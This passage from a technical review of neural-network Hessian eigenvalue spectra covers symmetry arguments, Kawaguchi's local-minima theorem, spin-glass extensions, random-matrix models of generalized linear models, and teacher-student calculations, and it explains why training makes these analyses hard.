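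For real data, the evidence is less direct. MNIST has no exact symmetry among its ten digits, but Arjevani finds an approximate one in the hidden activations of a trained network. The eigenvalues for the last one or two layers form narrow bands if we measure distances between weights in a way that respects this symmetry, but the bands spread into clusters in ordinary coordinates. The freedom to choose the distance might make a good match easier to find. Most of Arjevani's applications outside networks with two hidden layers are also only brief sketches.

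Arjevani raises a separate problem with Hessians measured in ReLU networks. If X is a standard normal variable, the average of max(0, X − w) has a second derivative of about 0.40 at w = 0. But for any single value of X, the function consists of two straight pieces, so software that differentiates example by example returns a second derivative of zero. The missing curvature comes from examples that cross the kink as w changes. Measured Hessians of ReLU networks can therefore omit part of the curvature of the expected loss, no matter how many examples are averaged.

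### The bulk before training

Symmetry also says something about the bulk at initialization, when the weights are random. Reordering the units of a hidden layer does not change the distribution of the starting weights, so the Hessian averaged over those weights must be symmetric under every reordering. Arjevani shows that, with two hidden layers of h units, the averaged Hessian has an eigenvalue that repeats at least (h − 1)² times. In a two-class network, this eigenvalue is at most

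(M/2dh)(1 − 1/π),

where d is the number of inputs and M is their mean squared length. It therefore shrinks as the network gets wider.

The average Hessian could differ greatly from that of a single network. But in the directions that share this eigenvalue, H1 contributes nothing and H0 cannot be negative, so if the average is small, most of the individual values must be small too. For the two classes in the plane and h = 1,000, the network has about a million weights, and Arjevani's bound places at least 92% of the eigenvalues between 0 and 0.1 with a probability of at least 90%.

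This result does not require the entries of the Hessian to be independent. It shows where most of the eigenvalues lie, but not the shape of their density, and it applies only before training.

### Where the explanations agree

The class and symmetry explanations overlap. In the ten-class example, the matrix P had nine equal eigenvalues because the network treated all ten classes alike, the kind of symmetry Arjevani uses. Unequal classes break this symmetry and spread out the nine outliers. Fort and Ganguli's model also estimates how large the outliers are compared with the noise. Arjevani's theory adds exact results for particular networks and covers regression.

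The depth and symmetry explanations also give consistent counts in a model of neural collapse, a state late in training in which examples of the same class have nearly identical hidden activations and the class averages are arranged symmetrically. The model is a two-layer linear network whose first layer stores a separate vector for each training example. With ten equal classes, the result of Deng and colleagues gives 10² = 100 eigenvalues in the larger group. Arjevani shows that the symmetry allows these 100 to separate into groups of 1, 9, 9 and 81, because in each layer the nine differences between classes can behave differently from the classes' overall average.

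Symmetry fixes the sizes of these groups of eigenvalues but not their positions, which depend on the data and the weights. Symmetry alone therefore does not determine which groups will stand out from the bulk. That dependence may explain why about ten outliers are visible in practice when the linear theory gives 100 large eigenvalues, but nobody has shown this for a trained nonlinear network.

The explanations make different predictions about some experiments. If we add outputs to a network without adding classes to the data, Fort and Ganguli's model predicts more outliers as long as the network gives the new outputs some probability. Making a linear network deeper should raise the larger group of eigenvalues in proportion to the depth L without changing their number. As we add data, the negative outliers of a teacher–student model should appear at a definite threshold, while the outliers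 that symmetry produces should persist even with unlimited data.

The tail of the bulk remains unexplained. Meterez and colleagues measured a power-law tail in a language model, but none of the following results predicts it. Fort and Ganguli model the noise with independent normal residuals, and Deng and colleagues obtain a second group of nearly equal eigenvalues. Montanari and Wang's bulk follows a generalized Marchenko–Pastur law. Arjevani bounds the size of the small eigenvalues but does not give their distribution.

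## Can the independence assumptions be removed?

For some models with a single layer of trainable weights, theorists can now derive the limiting density of the Hessian's eigenvalues instead of postulating it. They treat the data as random and calculate everything else from the formula for the loss. Nobody seems to have done this for a network that trains several layers. Attempts to repair the spin-glass argument have achieved less, because each keeps at least one of the independence assumptions that the people who proposed it called unrealistic.

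### The open problem of 2015

Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), who helped write the spin-glass paper, addressed its assumptions the same year in *Open Problem*. They wrote that the link between networks and spin glasses rests on "possibly unrealistic" assumptions, although experiments suggested that the link might be real. They asked whether theorists could strengthen the link by dropping some of the assumptions.

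Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, lists seven assumptions and explains why two of them were called unrealistic in the challenge. One is that the activity of a path through the network does not depend on the input. The other is that every path has its own independent input, although real paths share inputs. The remaining five concern the probability that a path is active, the distribution of the inputs, the redundancy of the weights, their even spread over the connections, and their restriction to a sphere.

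Fully removing the independence assumptions would require deriving a spin-glass energy, or something close to it, for a network in which paths share inputs and unit activations depend on those inputs.

### A theorem about minima

Kawaguchi answered a related question, whether poor local minima exist, without using a spin glass. In a linear network of any depth and width with squared loss, every local minimum is a global minimum, and every other critical point is a saddle. The theorem needs only mild conditions on the data, such as an input covariance matrix of full rank and no more outputs than inputs.

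For rectified networks, Kawaguchi drops five of the seven assumptions and keeps parts of the other two, namely that every path is active with the same probability ρ and that its activity is independent of the inputs and weights. The data can be arbitrary, paths share their inputs, the weights need not lie on a sphere, and the targets stay in the loss. Averaging over the path activities turns the output into that of a linear network, so the theorem for linear networks applies.

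This step averages the output before squaring the error. The average squared error would also include the variance of the output, which depends on the weights. If paths also switch on and off independently, this variance is (1 − ρ)/ρ times the sum of the paths' squared contributions. At ρ = ½ the factor is 1, so the extra term is not small in general. The theorem does not cover the loss that includes this term.

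The theorem would be false without the remaining independence assumption. Real rectified networks can have poor local minima, as the constructions that Frye cites show.

Kawaguchi's theorem does not predict a spectrum either. Once the path activities are averaged out and the data are arbitrary, the Hessian at given weights is a fixed matrix, and Kawaguchi notes that random-matrix theory is not enough. The proof instead uses the conditions that the first and second derivatives must satisfy at a local minimum.

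The theorem does raise a problem for any model that ties the index to the loss, because with two or more hidden layers, some saddles have no negative eigenvalues. One example is the origin in a chain of three weights with loss ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)². All nine second derivatives are zero there, so the index is 0 at a loss of 0.5. But raising all three weights to 0.1 lowers the loss to about 0.499, so the origin is not a minimum. In the two-weight network, the origin had the same loss but an index of ½. Such saddles may be rare, since in a linear network they can occur only where the product of the weight matrices between the hidden layers has less than the largest possible rank.

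### The spin glass with other activation functions

Baskerville and colleagues (2020) kept the spin-glass model but removed the restriction to rectified units. They approximated the activation function by a chain of straight segments, each with a slope and an intercept. The slopes replace the on–off activities of the rectified network. The intercepts add paths that start at hidden units and carry constants instead of inputs.

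These paths add a term to the energy that is not random. If S is the sum of the Λ distinct weights and p is the number of layers, the term is

ρ₁Sᵖ⁻¹ + ρ₂Sᵖ⁻² + … + ρₚ,

where the coefficients depend on the activation function. It varies along only one direction in weight space, the one that changes S, which makes it plausible that the number of critical points stays the same to leading exponential order. The layers of critical points survive in a weaker form. Between −Eₖ and −Eₖ₊₁, a critical point can have up to k + 2 negative eigenvalues instead of k. The theorem therefore no longer guarantees that the lowest layer contains only minima.

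Baskerville and colleagues keep both of the assumptions that the 2015 challenge called unrealistic. They model the active piece at each unit as a random variable independent of the data, and they give each path its own normal input. They also keep the assumption that the weights are redundant and evenly spread, and the constraint that they lie on a sphere. They extend the argument to several outputs and to cross-entropy, but only by approximating the loss as linear in the outputs, so the Gauss–Newton term H0 is still missing.

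Baskerville and colleagues also tested the assumption about switching. If each unit switched on independently and with the same probability for every input, all units would be on for nearly the same fraction of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and a probability of ½, these fractions would have a standard deviation of only 0.005. They measured the fractions in fully connected and convolutional networks, some untrained and some trained on MNIST to at least 97% accuracy. For rectified units, the fractions varied widely between units, except in an untrained fully connected network with normal inputs. The fraction of units that each input switched on varied less.

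The assumption therefore seems more reasonable before training than after. Even a perfect result would not have shown that the units are independent, because two units that always switch together are on for the same fraction of inputs.

### Making only the data random

Another approach uses neither the spin glass nor the postulated Wigner and Wishart matrices. In *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models*, Liao and Mahoney (2021) derive the Hessian of a model with a single layer of P weights, w. The training loss is the average of ℓ(y, wᵀx) over m examples. Each label y is drawn from a distribution that depends on the input x only through w*ᵀx, where w* is a hidden vector. This setup covers logistic regression, a single neuron, and phase retrieval, in which the label is (w*ᵀx)² and the task is to recover w*.

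Differentiating twice gives

H = (1/m) Σᵢ gᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ,

where gᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output wᵀxᵢ. The inputs are normal, with any mean μ and any covariance matrix C of bounded size. The weights are fixed independently of the data. P and m grow together, with φ = P/m.

If every gᵢ were 1 and C were the identity, H would be a Wishart matrix. In general, gᵢ depends on xᵢ, so the factors in the product are dependent, but only through two projections of the input, wᵀx and w*ᵀx. When C is the identity, the other P − 2 components are independent of g. The bulk is therefore the same as if g were independent of the whole input, and the directions w and w* can affect only outliers. Collins and Hayase's proof of freeness similarly confined the dependence to one direction.

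For μ = 0 and C = I, the equation for the Stieltjes transform G(z) becomes

z = 1/G + E[g/(1 − φgG)],

where E is the average over the distribution of g. The R transform is thus E[g/(1 − φgs)], an average of rescaled Marchenko–Pastur transforms. Its free cumulants are φᵏ⁻¹E[gᵏ], so the bulk has mean E[g] and variance φE[g²], and its shape depends on all the higher moments of g.

A general covariance matrix requires two more unknowns, a and d:

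G = average of 1/(z − ta),
d = φ · average of t/(z − ta),
a = E[g/(1 − gd)].

The first two averages run over the eigenvalues t of C. Solving the three equations together gives G, and from it the density.

### The shape of the bulk

With squared loss and a linear output, g is constant, so the Marchenko–Pastur law is exact when C is the identity. The law is also nearly right for logistic regression. If w has length 1, the variance of the bulk is only about 5% larger than that of a Marchenko–Pastur law with the same mean, because g = p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, varies little between examples. With the exponential loss exp(−yh), where h is the output, and labels unrelated to the inputs, the variance is 2.7 times that of the Marchenko–Pastur law with the same mean. Liao and Mahoney simulated both cases with 800 weights and 6,000 examples. The Marchenko–Pastur law appeared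 to fit logistic regression but not the exponential loss, while their own equation fitted both.

The bulk is bounded exactly when g and the eigenvalues of C are both bounded. In logistic regression g never exceeds ¼, so the bulk has an edge. With the exponential loss, g follows a log-normal distribution, which has no upper limit. A single example with a very large g produces an eigenvalue of about φg, so the tail of the spectrum follows the tail of g. Long tails can therefore arise even when the examples are independent and normal, although a log-normal tail is not the power law that Papyan and others measured in networks.

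An unbounded bulk can also absorb outliers as the matrix grows. Liao and Mahoney explain that this will happen to the one eigenvalue that stood apart from the rest in their simulation of phase retrieval. To get an outlier that persists, one has to cut off the largest values of g.

Unequal variances in the data can split the bulk of the Hessian's spectrum in two. Liao and Mahoney found one bulk when half the eigenvalues of the data covariance C were 1 and half were 2, but two bulks when they replaced the 2s with 4s. They offer this as an alternative to the view that the secondary bulks in network Hessians come from classes in the data.

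### How the two parts of the Hessian depend on each other

Phase retrieval allows an exact check of free addition, because its Hessian has both a Gauss–Newton term, H0, and a residual term, H1. With h = wᵀx and loss ¼(y − h²)², each matrix xxᵀ is multiplied by a = 2h² in H0 and by b = h² − y in H1. In Pennington and Bahri's model, the two terms are drawn independently, but here they share every vector x.

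The free cumulants of the true Hessian contain the averages of (a + b)ᵏ. Free addition of H0 and H1 would use the average of aᵏ plus the average of bᵏ, which leaves out the cross terms.

An example shows how much the cross terms matter. If the hidden vector w* has length 1, a perpendicular w with squared length ⅓ is a saddle of the expected loss. The true bulk there has mean 0, variance 4φ and third moment 0. Free addition gives the same mean and variance, but a third moment of −8φ². At φ = ½, this is a skewness of about −0.7 instead of 0.

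The mean and variance agree because the gradient is zero, as in Pennington and Bahri's rotation test. The dependence changes the third moment. The model is much simpler than a network, but it shows that H0 and H1 can fail to be free even when the data are independent and normal and the weights are independent of the data.

### Outliers without chosen spikes

In Liao and Mahoney's model, the data and the weights determine the spikes, so the theorist does not have to choose them. Only the directions of the input mean μ and the vectors Cw and Cw* can produce outliers. An outlier lies at a value of z where a 3 × 3 matrix has a zero eigenvalue.

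The mean of the data produces outliers in the familiar way. In logistic regression with w and w* both zero, g is ¼ for every example and the Hessian is a quarter of an ordinary data matrix. Let r be the squared length of μ. If C is the identity and r exceeds √φ, there is an outlier at

¼(1 + r)(1 + φ/r).

At φ = ¼, the threshold is r = 0.5. For r = 0.8, the outlier lies at 0.591, just beyond the edge of the bulk at 0.5625, and the squared overlap of its eigenvector with the direction of μ is 0.46. Raising r moves the outlier further out and increases the overlap.

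An outlier that comes from the weights can instead lie below the bulk. Suppose μ is zero and w has length 2. With unlimited data, the curvature is about 0.15 in most directions but only 0.06 along w, because inputs with a large component along w get confident predictions, which have a small g.

In simulations with 800 weights and 8,000 examples, this outlier emerged from the bulk as w grew longer and then merged back into it, but its eigenvector aligned more and more closely with w. The distance between an outlier and the bulk can therefore be a poor measure of this alignment.

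The theorems assume normal inputs, though Liao and Mahoney conjecture that they hold more generally. The theorems also require w to be independent of the data or a simple explicit function of them, such as the least-squares solution. This restriction is more serious because it excludes the minimum of a general training loss.

### Random starting weights

Before training, the weights are independent of the data, so this difficulty does not arise. In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the blocks of the Hessian at initialization, for linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer. They took the weights and inputs to be random and let the input dimension and the number of examples grow in proportion.

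The Hessian blocks that couple different units become smaller relative to the diagonal blocks as the number of classes, k, grows. The ratio falls as 1/√k in the hidden layer and as 1/k in the output layer with cross-entropy.

A rough calculation gives the same rates. The block for a single hidden unit contains a sum of k squared output weights, which grows as k. The block for two hidden units contains a sum of k products with random signs, which grows only as √k. In the output layer, the diagonal blocks contain probabilities of about 1/k, and the off-diagonal blocks contain products of two such probabilities. If the result carried over to the architecture of a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal blocks in the hidden layer would be roughly 0.003.

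The proof is harder because the state of a rectified unit depends on the input that multiplies it. Dong and colleagues first use Lindeberg interpolation, a technique from proofs of the central limit theorem, which replaces random variables with independent ones step by step and bounds the total change. The dependence weakens as the number of inputs grows. They then use a generalized Marchenko–Pastur law to find the spectrum of the decoupled matrix.

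The Hessian of a network with eight hidden units on CIFAR-100 had the predicted near-block structure at initialization. On synthetic data with 500 inputs and 500 classes, the blocks within each layer stayed visible throughout training. With cross-entropy loss, the part of the Hessian that couples the two layers began with a striped pattern that faded. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) explains the fading by showing that the pattern's size is proportional to the network's distance from its optimum.

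These results contradict the picture of the Hessian as a Wigner matrix, whose entries all have the same variance. But they do not determine the Hessian's spectrum, because small blocks can still affect the spectrum when there are many of them. For example, if a linear classifier gives each of k classes a probability of 1/k, each off-diagonal block is only 1/(k − 1) times the size of a diagonal block, but together the off-diagonal blocks make a fraction 1/k of the eigenvalues exactly zero.

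### At a known optimum

Another way to avoid training is to choose a problem whose solution is known in advance. Couto, Mourão and colleagues do this in *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025). They give the student network the same architecture as the teacher and evaluate the Hessian where the two networks have the same weights. The error is zero there, so H1 vanishes. The teacher's weights are independent normal variables, and the loss is an average over infinitely many standard normal inputs.

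For a linear network with d inputs, h hidden units and one output, let W₁ be the matrix of first-layer weights and v the vector of second-layer weights. The output is vᵀW₁x, and the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian are those of

W₁ᵀW₁ + |v|²I.

The first term has a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum. The second is a multiple of the identity, so it moves every eigenvalue up by the same amount. It also commutes with every matrix, so adding the terms does not require free probability. Since |v|² follows a scaled chi-square distribution, the eigenvalue density over many teachers is an ordinary convolution of the two laws, and simulations matched it.

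With d = h = 100, the network has 10,100 weights, but its Hessian has only 100 nonzero eigenvalues, most of them between about 1 and 5. Its entries are far from independent, yet a Marchenko–Pastur law still appears because it comes from the weight matrix rather than the data.

For nonlinear networks, Couto and colleagues derived upper bounds on the rank of the Hessian when the activation function is a polynomial, but they could study the spectra only numerically. When the activation was the error function, the Hessian always had full rank, and many of its eigenvalues were close to zero. The calculation also leaves out the effects of training. Its weights are independent because the teacher's weights are, and a student trained on a finite sample may not reach the teacher's weights.

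Linear networks can also be analyzed without any randomness. In *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026) derive the Hessian's eigenvalues for any depth, width and number of examples. For classification with squared loss, they find that the largest eigenvalue at a solution depends on the share of examples in the most common class. The derivation needs assumptions that they call impractical, but most of the predictions remained fairly accurate in experiments where they dropped these assumptions one at a time or added nonlinearities.

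### At a trained minimum

The calculation closest to a trained network is for the tree committee machine, a network whose hidden units each receive a separate part of the input. In *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine*, Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta (2026) train only the first layer, on standard normal inputs labelled by a teacher network with the same architecture. The loss is squared error plus a penalty of strength λ on large weights. The numbers of weights and examples grow in proportion, so φ stays fixed.

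They use the replica method, which physicists developed for spin glasses. It finds the average logarithm of a random quantity by averaging the quantity's n-th power for whole numbers n and then letting n tend to zero. The last step is not rigorous, so the results are predictions rather than theorems.

The calculation first describes the typical minima by the squared length of the weights, their overlap with the teacher's weights, and the overlap between two minima. It then derives the Hessian's spectrum from these numbers. For squared loss, the Stieltjes transform solves a cubic equation, as in Pennington and Bahri's model, but its coefficients follow from the training problem instead of from the variances that their model assumes.

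Annesi and colleagues compared the result with gradient descent on networks with 2,000 weights and 20 hidden units. When the teacher's output was a real number, the predicted spectrum matched closely. When the teacher gave only a sign, the match was also close for small and large amounts of data. For intermediate amounts, if λ was small, the minima formed a hierarchy of clusters, and the predicted shape was slightly off. Annesi and colleagues suspect that gradient descent had not had time to reach the typical minima. The mismatch may also come partly from approximating the hierarchy by a single level of clusters, although they found that this had little effect on other quantities.

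In this intermediate range, the lower edge of the bulk of the tree committee's full Hessian lies exactly at zero and stays there as the amount of data changes, which the simulations confirm. In the Wishart-plus-Wigner model, the edge touches zero at only one energy for each φ. A model that draws H0 and H1 independently has no mechanism that would keep the edge at zero.

Like free addition, the calculation gives only a limiting density, so it misses the outliers. With plenty of data, some eigenvalues separate from the lower side of the bulk. There are as many of them as there are hidden units, and their eigenvectors point towards the teacher's weights. Montanari and Wang's theorems do cover outliers of this general kind.

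### Why training is the obstacle

None of these calculations covers a network that trains several layers on structured data.

| Model | Weights | Inputs | Layers of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| generalized linear model | fixed, independent of the data | normal, any covariance | one |
| blocks at initialization | random, untrained | independent entries | one or two |
| linear student at the teacher's weights | random, at a known optimum | standard normal, unlimited | two |
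| tree committee | trained | standard normal | two, one of them trained |

Structured data pose a separate difficulty, because a normal distribution is fixed by its mean and covariance, which do not capture the edges and shapes in images. Arjevani shows that some symmetries of the average Hessian at initialization hold for any data distribution, but symmetry alone does not give the eigenvalue density.

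Training is harder to handle because it makes the weights depend on every example. This dependence can be strong. In linear least squares, the error on a training example is 1 − q times the error the fit would have made on it if we had left that example out, where q = xᵀH⁻¹x/m is the example's leverage. The average leverage over the examples is φ, so at φ = ½, including an example in the training data typically halves the error on it.

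In least squares this does not change the Hessian, since g is always 1. In a nonlinear model, gᵢ depends on the output on example i, and training shifts that output by an amount that depends on the inverse of the Hessian. The Hessian therefore depends on its own inverse, and the two must be calculated together. In the tree committee, a few numbers are enough to determine both, because the hidden units do not share inputs, the second layer is fixed, and the penalty λ keeps the weights from drifting along flat directions.

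In an ordinary network, the hidden units share their inputs, and each example shifts the weights of all the layers together. The proof for the generalized linear model also relied on leaving nearly all directions of the input untouched. In the network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, the hidden units receive 100 projections of the input, which generally determine it, so no independent directions remain. Fan and Wang avoid this problem for untrained networks by working through the layers one at a time, but their method requires weights independent of the data. After training, most Hessian eigenvalues are also close to zero, so the inverse is very large in most directions, and a small error in a model of the Hessian can become a large error in the predicted weights.
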